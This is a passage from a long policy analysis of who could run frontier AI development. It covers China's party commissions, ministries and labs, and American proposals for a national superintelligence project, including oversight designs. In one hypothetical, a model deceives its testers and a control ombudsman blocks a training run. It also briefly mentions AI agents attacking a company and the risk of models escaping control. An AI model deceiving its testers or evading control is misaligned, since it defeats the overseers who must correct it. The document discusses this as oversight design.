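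A headquarters would need a statute to outlast Trump. The law would have to let Clayton's office demand information from labs, give it money for its own testers, and specify when it could delay a release or stop a training run. It would also have to name the congressional committees that oversee the office. Clayton already answers questions from the intelligence committees, but they have little reason to examine what he does about farming or the water supply.

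Testers would be the easiest part of a headquarters to find, because Congress could move the Commerce Department's testing centre to Clayton's office. But Trahan's bill would strengthen the centre within Commerce, and a Congress that shared her distrust of the task force might prefer to build a headquarters there.

Mandatory breach reporting could settle part of that choice, because the agency that received the reports would soon know more about failures inside the labs than any other part of the government. If Clayton's February report recommends this requirement, he will have to say whether the labs should notify his own office, the NSA or a civilian agency.

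## China's party, state and military bodies for AI today

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission is the closest thing China has to an AI headquarters, because it chooses major research projects and coordinates national laboratories. Its head, Ding Xuexiang, outranks every minister whose help he would need, whereas in the US, Jay Clayton can't give orders to the cabinet members on his task force. But outsiders know little about what the commission does on AI, and private firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot train the country's strongest models.

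### Why a party commission can direct ministries

The Politburo Standing Committee, seven people led by Xi Jinping, makes China's most important decisions. The wider Politburo has about two dozen members. Below them, party commissions prepare decisions in fields such as foreign affairs, national security and cyberspace, and check that the government carries them out. The government consists of the State Council, which is the cabinet, and its ministries.

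Ministries have the same rank, so one can't give another a binding order. If the science ministry wanted a laboratory to have first claim on new electricity supplies, it would have to persuade the planning commission or appeal to the State Council's leaders. A party commission can settle such a dispute in the name of the party's Central Committee. Each ministry has a party group, usually led by the minister, that must carry out the Central Committee's decisions. The party also controls ministers' appointments, so a minister who resisted would risk his job. Zhou Enlai's bomb committee had the same power in 1962.

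A commission doesn't need a statute. The party leadership and the State Council created Ding's commission in March 2023 through a joint plan for reorganising the party and the government. Courts and the legislature have no practical way to review its decisions.

### Ding's commission and its office

Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, lists the four tasks that plan gives the commission. The commission deliberates on national science strategy, strengthens the party's leadership of science, decides on major research projects, and coordinates national laboratories and the exchange of technology between civilians and the armed forces. It replaced four groups under the State Council, one of them chaired by the premier, so the reorganisation moved authority over science from the government to the party.

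For more than a year, the party did not announce who led the commission. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, identified Ding as its head from a state media report of June 2024. Ding trained as a materials scientist, worked for years as one of Xi's closest aides, and now sits on the Standing Committee. He was still the commission's director in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). Cheung expects Xi to keep the final say, because the commission reports to him either directly or through bodies that he leads.

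The science ministry serves as the commission's permanent office. Before the reorganisation it had 364 authorised posts, and more than 1,000 people counting its affiliated organisations, which is an unusually large staff for a party commission. But the staff write plans and manage grants, and Cheung reports that many scientists resent officials with limited expertise controlling research money. A headquarters that had to judge whether a training run was dangerous would need experts from elsewhere.

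The rest of the membership is secret, although the natural resources ministry has inadvertently disclosed that its minister belongs. Since that ministry is not especially important for technology, Cheung infers that the commission's membership is broad. A large commission can get many ministries to cooperate but would be poorly suited to making urgent decisions about an AI model. Ding may leave those decisions to the commission's "special groups". Their members and subjects are also undisclosed, so a group on frontier AI could already exist without outsiders knowing.

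Cheung quotes the science minister, Yin Hejun, as saying in 2024 that the new arrangements had sped up work in AI, quantum technology, medicine and energy. Yin added that the commission had approved several major national projects. Only one of these, on deep-earth exploration and minerals, was public when Cheung wrote. Yin had an obvious interest in praising the arrangements, and he didn't say what the commission had decided about AI.

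### A national AI project that works by grants

China has a "national major science and technology project" for new-generation AI. Its public part works more like a research council than a Manhattan Project, with a special office that selects and monitors projects. The office issued its first call for 2025 proposals in November 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, carried another call in June 2026.

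The latest call, which ScienceNet published on 27 November 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. A university, institute or company assembles a team, normally from no more than ten organisations. They sign an agreement on who does what, how they share the money and who owns the intellectual property.
2. A ministry, a provincial science department or another approved body recommends the proposal.
3. The special office checks the paperwork, and the project leader defends the proposal before experts.
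4. The office funds the best proposals, reviews them at key stages and decides whether to continue its support.

State bodies may not lead or join a project. The researchers stay with their employers, and the team chooses which participants own the results. The office can stop paying for a project, but the rules give it no power over an AI company that never applied. The office's contact numbers have Shanghai's area code, so it is probably based there rather than in the ministry in Beijing.

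The sums are small for frontier AI. Tianjin Daily (2026) reports that a Tianjin University team is building an AI agent for materials science with 100 million yuan, including 20 million (about $3 million) from the central budget. An earlier version of the national project offered 560 million yuan for 22 tasks, an average of about 25 million each, according to the science ministry's 2020 guide. By comparison, Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

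One university project is weak evidence of the total budget. The special office also calls these its "public" projects, which suggests that it may assign others in private. If Beijing wanted to pay a chosen laboratory to train a frontier model, it would be very unlikely to invite applications on a website.

### The other candidates

The National Development and Reform Commission, the State Council's planning agency, is best placed to supply a project with electricity and data centres. It helps write the five-year plans and decides which large investments the state supports. The Wire China reports that the commission announced a 1 trillion yuan guidance fund, which uses public money to attract private investors. The commission also promotes "AI Plus", a policy of putting AI into the rest of the economy. In November 2026 it promised to extend the policy by 2030, according to People's Daily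 Online (2026).

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology knows the companies better. Its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) had to carry the names of eight bodies, including the planning agency, the commerce ministry and the cyberspace regulator, because a ministry can't command the others. The plan's goals for 2027, as listed by the Cyprus News Agency, include putting three to five general-purpose models to work in manufacturing, building 100 sets of industrial data and promoting 500 typical uses. These goals are for technology that companies already sell, and the ministry could meet them without running a laboratory.

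The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a state regulator and the office of a party commission, has the clearest power to stop a product. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The American NSA can only ask a company to wait. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops and uses internally, so they wouldn't catch a dangerous system before release. They also deal mainly with content, data and social stability. The agency can keep political criticism out of a chatbot, but it may not have people who can test whether the chatbot could break into a power company's systems.

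The Ministry of State Security would be more useful for guarding an AI project than for managing one. It handles foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and a 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work. It could therefore screen researchers, look for spies and demand information from a lab. It has taken some public interest in AI, since the translation blog *2026* (Cowhig, 2026) lists a State Security text on AI and national security. The ministry reveals little about its work, so its low profile is poor evidence that its role is small.

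The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, and not to the State Council. Cheung describes the 995 Leading Small Group, which sits under the military commission and oversees defence technology. The military commission also has a Science and Technology Commission, which looks for new technologies with military uses. A separate party commission handles military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Ding's commission deals mostly with civilian science. AI involves all of these bodies, and only Xi has authority over every one of them.

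In April 2024 Xi broke up the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic operations, and replaced it with three forces directly under the Central Military Commission. The Aerospace Force operates in space. The Information Support Force runs military networks and would have to connect AI to the rest of the armed forces. The Cyberspace Force handles cyber operations and would want the best models for hacking. Neither of the last two has any known record of training frontier models, so they are more likely to press a headquarters for access than to become one.

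### State laboratories and company labs

The government also supports laboratories that train their own models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, publishes the Intern family of open models. According to United Daily News, the laboratory was promoting a new operating system for AI agents in April 2026, and Hu Xia, one of its leading scientists, said the laboratory's focus on safety was meant to produce AI that is safe by design. The laboratory would be an obvious source of testers.

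The Shanghai laboratory has also relied on a private company for part of its work. Its researchers built Intern-S1, a scientific model released in July 2025, on Alibaba's open Qwen3. Its larger successor, Intern-S1-Pro, followed in February 2026 with about 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which makes it the world's largest open model by that count, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. It would be odd for a government laboratory to lead a national project while companies had both the larger models and the customers whose complaints help to improve them, although size is a crude measure of ability and the Shanghai model is designed mainly for science.

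Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen specialises in computing. Its Cloud Brain II machine has 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. In 2021 the laboratory and Huawei used 2,048 such chips to train PanGu-α, an early Chinese language model. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the same number of Nvidia chips, which were much faster. V3 became famous around the world, unlike PanGu-α, partly because DeepSeek had three more years of published research to draw on. This suggests that a laboratory with a few thousand chips could do serious work if it had the right engineers.

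Those engineers have tended to leave for companies. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, one of the largest models of its day. Tang Jie, who led the work, was also a founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who took part, went on to found Moonshot. Another organisation, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is taking a different approach to AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will achieve it and wants agents that learn from little data and have values of their own.

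The state could close the gap in computing more easily than the gap in staff. In July 2026 Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a computing cluster, at a conference in Shanghai that Xi opened (HK01, 2026). Huawei designed it to join 8,192 chips, twice as many as Cloud Brain II has, and the chips are newer. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) quotes Zhang Yuzhuo, who supervises the centrally owned state companies, telling them to become key providers of AI computing. Since October a new state company, the National Data Group, has been responsible for pooling and selling data, with support from state telecoms and power firms (The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*). The state could therefore own most of what goes into a model even if it doesn't own the company that trains it.

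### How the state already steers companies

American export controls make AI chips scarce in China, so a government that influences who gets them can influence who trains the best models. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes subsidised computing and a national network intended to pool public and private data centres, but also calls the allocation of chips to companies inefficient. In autumn 2025, the press reported that the cyberspace regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and that officials had required new data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. These more direct interventions helped Huawei and hurt labs that preferred Nvidia. Beijing was evidently willing to slow its best companies to gain independence from American suppliers.

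The state can also keep researchers in the country. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. China's counter-espionage law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security once abroad. Such limits protect secrets, but they also weaken researchers' bargaining position. A Chinese engineer who can't leave has fewer alternatives to a government project than the physicists at Los Alamos, who could threaten to go elsewhere.

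Party organisations inside companies are weaker evidence of control than they sound. Party rules call for one wherever at least three party members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the managers make them. In a private company, the party organisation promotes party policy and has no formal right to manage the business, but it gives officials a permanent contact who can pass on instructions and report what the company is doing. The state also holds 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which lets it choose one of three directors.

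Procurement records are the best evidence on military-civil fusion because they show whom the armed forces have hired. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used language models to find and sort the notices, checked a sample by hand, and studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

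Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. As a group, the companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions, but only about three each. Eleven of the fifteen most successful organisations were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to defence, led by the electronics, aerospace and arms conglomerates. Fusion has brought many newcomers into military AI without displacing the old suppliers.

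Most of the purchases were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of roughly $256,000 each. The researchers defined AI broadly to include drones, virtual reality and logistics systems. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a related study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of the PLA's requests to suppliers, found that the PLA wanted tools to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data. These records show the PLA buying applications, and contracts of this size could not pay for a frontier model.

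The figures have a serious limit, because McFaul and colleagues could see only public notices and the PLA would keep its most sensitive work secret. They warn that their sample may not be representative. Some companies may also have hidden ties to the state. The public market is growing, though. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a fifth more.

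### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

RAND found in 2025 that Chinese leaders mainly wanted AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and that debate in Beijing was less abstract than in Washington. American advocates of a government AI project, by contrast, often assume that China is racing towards AGI. The Chinese government measures its success by sales and adoption, and is ahead of schedule on those measures. It hoped to have an AI industry worth $100 billion by 2030, and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Officials now put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion) and say that over 30 percent of large manufacturers use AI, according to Anadolu Agency (2026).

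Policy texts from 2026 mostly support RAND's reading. Ding's five principles for AI, given in April, include building on practical use and China's strong industrial base, and always keeping AI under human control (China Media Group's report in the Serbian newspaper Kurir). In October the party and the cabinet issued guidelines on "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* describes plans to make AI part of traditional industries, cars, phones and robots. In the guidelines, the party and cabinet also threaten to hold officials responsible for major losses from "blind investment", which will make officials wary of investing heavily in a technology that may not arrive.

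William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have long argued the opposite, that China takes AGI seriously but is trying several routes to it, including AI modelled on the brain and robots that learn from the physical world. They say Westerners who watch only for giant language models will miss it. Some recent policy fits this view. In December 2026 the industry ministry promised to encourage research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

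Official texts also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to pay attention to AGI. A month earlier, Zhu Songchun had proposed that China treat AGI as it had once treated the atomic bomb and the satellite. Jiemian News (2026) reports that Shanghai's August 2026 plan for strategic industries includes a scientific research platform led by AGI.

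But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and local officials use it loosely. Shanghai's economy and information commission (2025) held a competition for AGI tasks that covered robots, scientific models, spatial intelligence, groups of cooperating agents and brain-inspired systems. The city's science commission and Shanghai AI Laboratory also ran a research programme on "AGI large models". The call for proposals (2025) included models that improve themselves, which sounds like AGI research. But according to the list of awards (2025), the city gave 21 projects a total of 9.75 million yuan, or about $65,000 each, which is enough for a small university team.

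Chinese companies are more explicit than the government about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, have both called it their goal, and Wu has also talked of superintelligence beyond it. Beijing could therefore get AGI without ever making it a national aim, just by letting its companies carry on, and decide afterwards what to do with it.

RAND has the better case on what the government has funded openly. Its evidence on intentions is weaker, since China kept its bomb programme secret and would have good reason to hide an AGI project from a rival that controls the supply of advanced chips. The government is also becoming more interested in using AI for scientific research, which gives it more reason to care about frontier models than uses such as inspecting car parts do. HK01 reports that the October guidelines are the first such top-level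 document on productive forces to include AI for science. Ding made a similar appeal in July, telling the national academies to use AI to speed up discovery (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026)).

Li Guojie, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, thinks AI for science could become irreversible before AGI arrives. According to HK01, he worries that laboratories and industries will come to rely on AI because it is efficient, and then be unable to go back. He wants people to keep the power to decide and a way to reverse course. If he is right, Beijing may need someone to control advanced AI even if it never sets out to build AGI.

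### Three forms a central project could take

Ding often invokes the whole-nation system that Chinese officials associate with the nuclear bomb. In May 2026 he visited a memorial to the old weapons and satellite programme and urged leading technology companies to make original breakthroughs (China's State Council (2026)). The October guidelines include a promise to use an updated version of the system, which the science ministry manages. Officials could apply it to frontier AI in at least three ways, shown in the table as projections from existing organisations.

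| | Party commission with a special office | National laboratory | Designated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | A member of the Politburo Standing Committee | A director who answers to the party commission or a ministry | Company managers, under instructions from Beijing |
| Computers and weights | Stay with several organisations, which the office can direct | Belong to the state | Belong to the companies, perhaps with state-supplied chips |
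| Researchers | On loan, or still with their employers | Employees of the laboratory | Employees of the companies |
| Who can order a halt | The commission's chair | The director or the commission | Managers, or officials who can withhold chips and approvals |
| Legal and financial basis | A party decision and the central budget | The state budget | Contracts, state investment and the companies' own money |

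None of the three would have an independent overseer. The party's inspectors could investigate corruption or disloyalty, but they would be enforcing the leadership's decisions.

A **party commission with a special office** would most closely resemble the bomb programme. It could be fast, because the office could take engineers from one company, chips from another and electricity from a province. One sign of it might be state media reporting that Ding or Xi had chaired a meeting on frontier AI. Provinces might also provide clues. More than ten had science commissions by mid-2024, many led jointly by the party secretary and the governor, and their websites sometimes reveal what the central leadership prefers to keep quiet. Beijing's municipal science authority disclosed how often the national commission had met, and the natural resources ministry identified one of the commission's members.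 Analysts could also watch for senior engineers from rival companies leaving their jobs without explanation at about the same time.

A **national laboratory** would need a large site, so outsiders could detect it more easily. Satellite pictures could show a data centre and its power lines, and state telecoms or electricity companies might publish tenders for the work. The laboratory would have to hire widely, and researchers who used to publish might stop. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory both expand in normal times, so a new building alone would prove little. A better sign would be a laboratory suddenly getting the best available chips while companies were short of them. This form would give the state the most control over the model weights, but the laboratory would start with fewer experienced people than the companies it was supposed to overtake.

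The government has already tried a mild version of the third form, **designated firms**. In 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as a "national team" for AI and gave each a field, such as self-driving cars or smart cities. Officials still like to let companies lead. In March 2026 Qin Haoyuan of the science ministry called for AI research led jointly by companies and universities, according to United Daily News (2026). In July the industry ministry and six other departments invited teams to compete for 24 research tasks under an approach the notice called "government-guided, enterprise-driven" (Global Times' *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech*). Cheung counts two dozen national innovation consortia that include private companies, though centrally owned state companies lead them.

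To turn this into a frontier project, Beijing would have to replace open competition with a few chosen companies. These might get chips that their rivals could not buy, or a state fund might take a stake in each of them. Travel limits might spread from founders to ordinary engineers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released open-weight models, and a state that regarded the weights as strategic would want them to stop. One company might close its models to earn more from them, as OpenAI did, but if several did so within weeks of each other, an order from Beijing would be the more likely explanation.

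## Proposals for a single American superintelligence project

Americans who want a single superintelligence project usually argue that Washington must organise one before Beijing does. A congressional commission recommended such a project in 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted one the same year, and Jeremie and Edouard Harris worked out how to run one in 2025. By December 2026 the government had not started one. Four companies planned to spend about three times as much in 2026 as a national project would get if it were funded at the Apollo moon programme's peak level. These companies would have to supply many of the project's computers, so the government could hardly build it without them. Critics object mainly that a single project would concentrate too much power. They probably have the better case, because the government could help protect several companies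 from spies without merging them.

### The commission's two measures

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, according to MeriTalk. The commission's definition of AGI requires systems that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (Washington Times, 2024), so it was asking for something close to superintelligence.

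They proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so a company that needs three years to build a data centre can't be sure the government will still be paying when it opens. A multiyear contract removes much of that risk.

The Pentagon would also give AI work a DX rating, the higher of two priority grades under the Defense Production Act and a modern counterpart to Groves's AAA rating. A DX rating could move a government data centre to the front of the queue for electrical transformers. But it wouldn't create any more transformers, and the Chinese factories that make many of the parts could ignore it.

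Neither measure settles who would direct the work, own the model weights or be able to stop a training run. Congress could adopt both and make the government a very large customer without creating a headquarters. Hyperdimensional's essay *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes the commission as well respected in Washington and recalls that the recommendation caused a stir among AI policy researchers. But the commission can only advise, and Congress has not created the programme.

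### Aschenbrenner's forecast two years on

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called it the only sane option.

He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. The researchers might not work for the government, because his model was the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, so that Congress would know more about it than it had about the atomic bomb. Once the immediate danger had passed, the companies would sell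 civilian versions, as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner argued that a start-up could not protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service that made them a top target. He also thought it absurd to let a chief executive command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He thought regulation would be too slow if AI began to improve itself within months. Officials might learn at the same time that a model was showing warning signs and that China had stolen its weights. Somebody would then need the authority to decide whether to delay the next training run.

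He was partly right about what would alarm Washington. He named autonomous hacking of critical systems as a possible trigger. In 2026, Mythos found thousands of software flaws and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the government responded with a voluntary review, a one-page accord and a coordinating task force. The labs are still rivals, and Congress refused even $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

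Aschenbrenner's deadline is still up to two years away, and "some form" is vague enough that a supporter could count the Genesis Mission. His predictions of a merger and a secure research site are better tests, and there is no public sign of either. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises that AGI is coming and that armed forces will need it, but disputes that a state takeover follows. Events in 2026 so far favour this reply, because officials treated Mythos as a national security matter but left Anthropic in control of it.

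### How the Harrises would run it

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by the Harrises of the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes the organisation in far more detail. They don't insist that the government launch a project, but they want it to solve the practical problems before a crisis forces it to start one. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed interviewees, and they redacted many passages. Outsiders therefore can't check some of their most striking claims, including that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

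After talking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, they concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department, with support from the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Energy Department has little experience with the computers that train modern AI, but it understands infrastructure, security and the control of dangerous technology. It might fund a consortium of federally funded research centres to oversee the work.

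Most of the specialists the Harrises asked, including some in government, thought officials would be bad at running such a project day to day. They therefore want a public-private partnership in which AI companies build the models and the government supervises, closely watching security, the risk of losing control of a model, and the integrity of the chain of command.

This resembles the way the Energy Department already runs its laboratories, except that private investors would provide much of the money. In return, they would receive a share of the profits from any model the project decided it could sell securely. If several labs merged, the government could divide these profits according to what each lab was worth when they merged. The government would pay for security, research on control, and oversight, because investors have little reason to fund them. The Harrises want Congress to provide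 "no-year" money, which an agency can keep if it is unspent at the end of the fiscal year. Congress rarely agrees to this because doing so weakens its control over the agency.

The profit share would keep investors interested, but it would also give them a reason to press for sales, since an official who held back a model would delay their returns. The Harrises acknowledge a related danger, that the largest labs might capture their regulators.

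The project would train its models in new data centres on undeveloped land far from any city. Foreign agents would find it harder to watch or infiltrate such a site, and fewer residents would be at risk if an enemy attacked it. Several teams had studied existing data centres and provisionally concluded that none could be upgraded to the necessary standard. At one site that the Harrises visited, a former special forces operator thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The new data centres would use too much electricity for their locations to stay secret.

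It is less clear who would work there. The Harrises expect many of the best researchers to see superintelligence as a calling and so accept a remote site and close surveillance. They would replace slow government clearances with quicker private background checks. But they also report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, and they treat foreign ties as a serious security risk. Strict screening could therefore exclude a large part of the staff the project needed.

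### Who could say no

The Harrises want several leaders to sign off on a training run that might produce major weapons capabilities. Each would represent a different concern, such as strategy, security or control. A former senior intelligence executive suggested adding an ombudsman for AI control, a full-time technical expert with some authority over development and use throughout the project. The ombudsman would report directly to the project's leadership, because signs that a model is escaping control may be ambiguous and managers in a race will be tempted to dismiss them.

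Suppose intelligence reports put a Chinese lab three months behind the American project. The strategy leader wants to start the next training run at once, and the security leader has found no breach. The ombudsman reports that the current model has deceived its testers, so the control leader refuses to sign. The Harrises leave open how many signatures a major decision should need. If one refusal is enough to block the run, it doesn't start. If a majority can decide, it goes ahead, and the ombudsman can appeal only to the project's head, who may be more eager than anyone to proceed.

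An internal official also can't guarantee that Congress hears of the dispute. To address this, the Harrises propose legal protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report problems, and an oversight team that talks to researchers without going through their managers. Hastings-Woodhouse's published design describes in more detail than theirs how a project might arrange its internal checks.

The Harrises model their chain of command on the one for nuclear weapons. They point out that some commanders have delegated authority, with extra checks, so the president does not have to make every nuclear decision personally. Cyber operators in an AI project might similarly act on their own within narrow limits, while larger decisions went to someone more accountable to voters. The project's leaders would also need the power to halt development if they found a serious security breach, evidence that nobody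 could control the next model, or signs that oversight was failing.

The Harrises want these rules in place before the project needs them, because a political appointee with a four-year job could end up more powerful than any leader in history. They admit that nobody has experience designing such a system. They also leave some of the hardest questions open, including who would check the instructions that staff give to a dangerous model, and how to remove a leader whom a foreign power had compromised.

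The Harrises say defence alone can't protect the project, so it would also have an offensive counterintelligence team to disrupt Chinese AI work from the first day. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but argue that any American company close to superintelligence would provoke China anyway. The head of the project would then be responsible for covert operations as well as research, which would give Congress much more to oversee.

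### What an AI Manhattan Project would cost

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much compute a national project could muster, without predicting or recommending one. Epoch AI, a research institute, published the estimate in its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American national output, or $122 billion a year in a 2025 economy. NASA took about 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the larger figure and worked out what it would buy over three years:

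1. The project spends 80 percent of its money on hardware. Each dollar spent on a current Nvidia H100 chip buys about 22 billion calculations per second, and this improves by 30 percent a year.
2. After three years, the project has enough chips for about 1.7 × 10²² calculations per second at full speed.
3. It trains one model for 100 days, at 40 percent of full speed but with less precise arithmetic that doubles the rate. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

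Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that one project would get nearly all the chips. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Their headline estimate lies between the two results. It is 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. Berg and Ho think new gas plants could supply this without delaying the project for long.

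The companies' spending has since far exceeded the Apollo budget. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 percent more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

| | Amount for one year | Share of the four companies' plans |
|---|---|---|
| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.2% |
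| Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, as Berg and Ho calculate it | $122 billion | 17% |
| NASA's peak share during Apollo, as Berg and Ho calculate it | $244 billion | 34% |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | 100% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the companies' lead, because their total includes warehouses, offices and data centres abroad. Even if only half of it went to American AI data centres, they would spend about $360 billion, nearly 50% more than the Apollo budget. At Apollo's level, the government would need three years to spend what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

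The government could own the Manhattan Project's plants because it paid for nearly all of them. In AI it would be a minority investor and would compete for chips with much larger customers unless it ordered manufacturers to serve it first. The quickest way to get a huge amount of compute would be to pool what the companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

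Taking over the best-known AI start-ups would not achieve this. A May 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. The project would also need Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. It would probably have to let these companies keep most of the data centres and either lease capacity or order them to provide it, as the Harrises' reliance on private money implies.

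However, the Harrises think nobody can make the companies' data centres secure enough. A president could have a very large project soon in buildings that foreign spies might enter, or a better protected one later on a new site. The state could plausibly own a guarded site for the most sensitive work, but Congress would have to approve far more money for AI than it has so far been willing to consider.

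### An open programme like Apollo

Some critics accept the need for a national effort but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want an open, civilian programme like Apollo. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

They argue that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful in thousands of fields, and that the country that applies it most widely will benefit more than the one that invents it. Their programme would therefore help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices spread new methods among farmers. It would fund uses in education and health care, kinds of AI research that companies neglect, and safety and security work. It would also build shared national data and expand electricity production. American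 diplomats would try to avoid a militarised race with China.

Chessen and Martell put the cost of each historical programme at about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or $100 billion today. This is half of Berg and Ho's Apollo figure, probably because Berg and Ho counted NASA's entire budget in its peak year.

Their strongest argument is that a secret military project would make Americans more suspicious of AI, much as they think the association with nuclear weapons and fear of invisible radiation turned the public against nuclear power. But Apollo, though open and civilian, was also a race against the Soviet Union, so a similar AI programme wouldn't necessarily calm Beijing. Their plan is also much more about spreading AI than commanding its development. They call for the government to help protect expensive models from theft, but don't propose an office that could stop a company from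 training one.

### A company open to the world's investors

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AGI in private companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. He describes a version with one American company, AGI Corp, but takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. Foreign governments, including rivals, could each own perhaps up to 20 percent. The US government could still regulate the company, vet its staff, block dangerous products and halt the development of new models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

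Bostrom hopes that investors in many countries would then want the company to succeed, and that a rival government with a stake would feel slightly less need to race. He also argues that nationalisation would be less fair than it sounds, because it would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. He puts the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality where 1 means one person owns everything, at 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

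These figures describe who owns the project better than who controls it. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares with different voting rights, for example 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 99 percent of the shares had one vote each and the other 1 percent had 1,000 each, the holders of that 1 percent would have about 91 percent of the votes. He would like voting rights to be widely held too, but founders and early investors would have a strong incentive to keep them.

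His plan also conflicts with the Harrises' on security. He would spread data centres across several countries, as far as security allowed, so that Washington could not easily seize the company, whereas they want guarded sites deep inside the United States. His plan would require the government to give up powers it has just used. It would struggle to persuade foreign investors that it would respect their rights in a more powerful system only months after barring foreigners from Fable 5.

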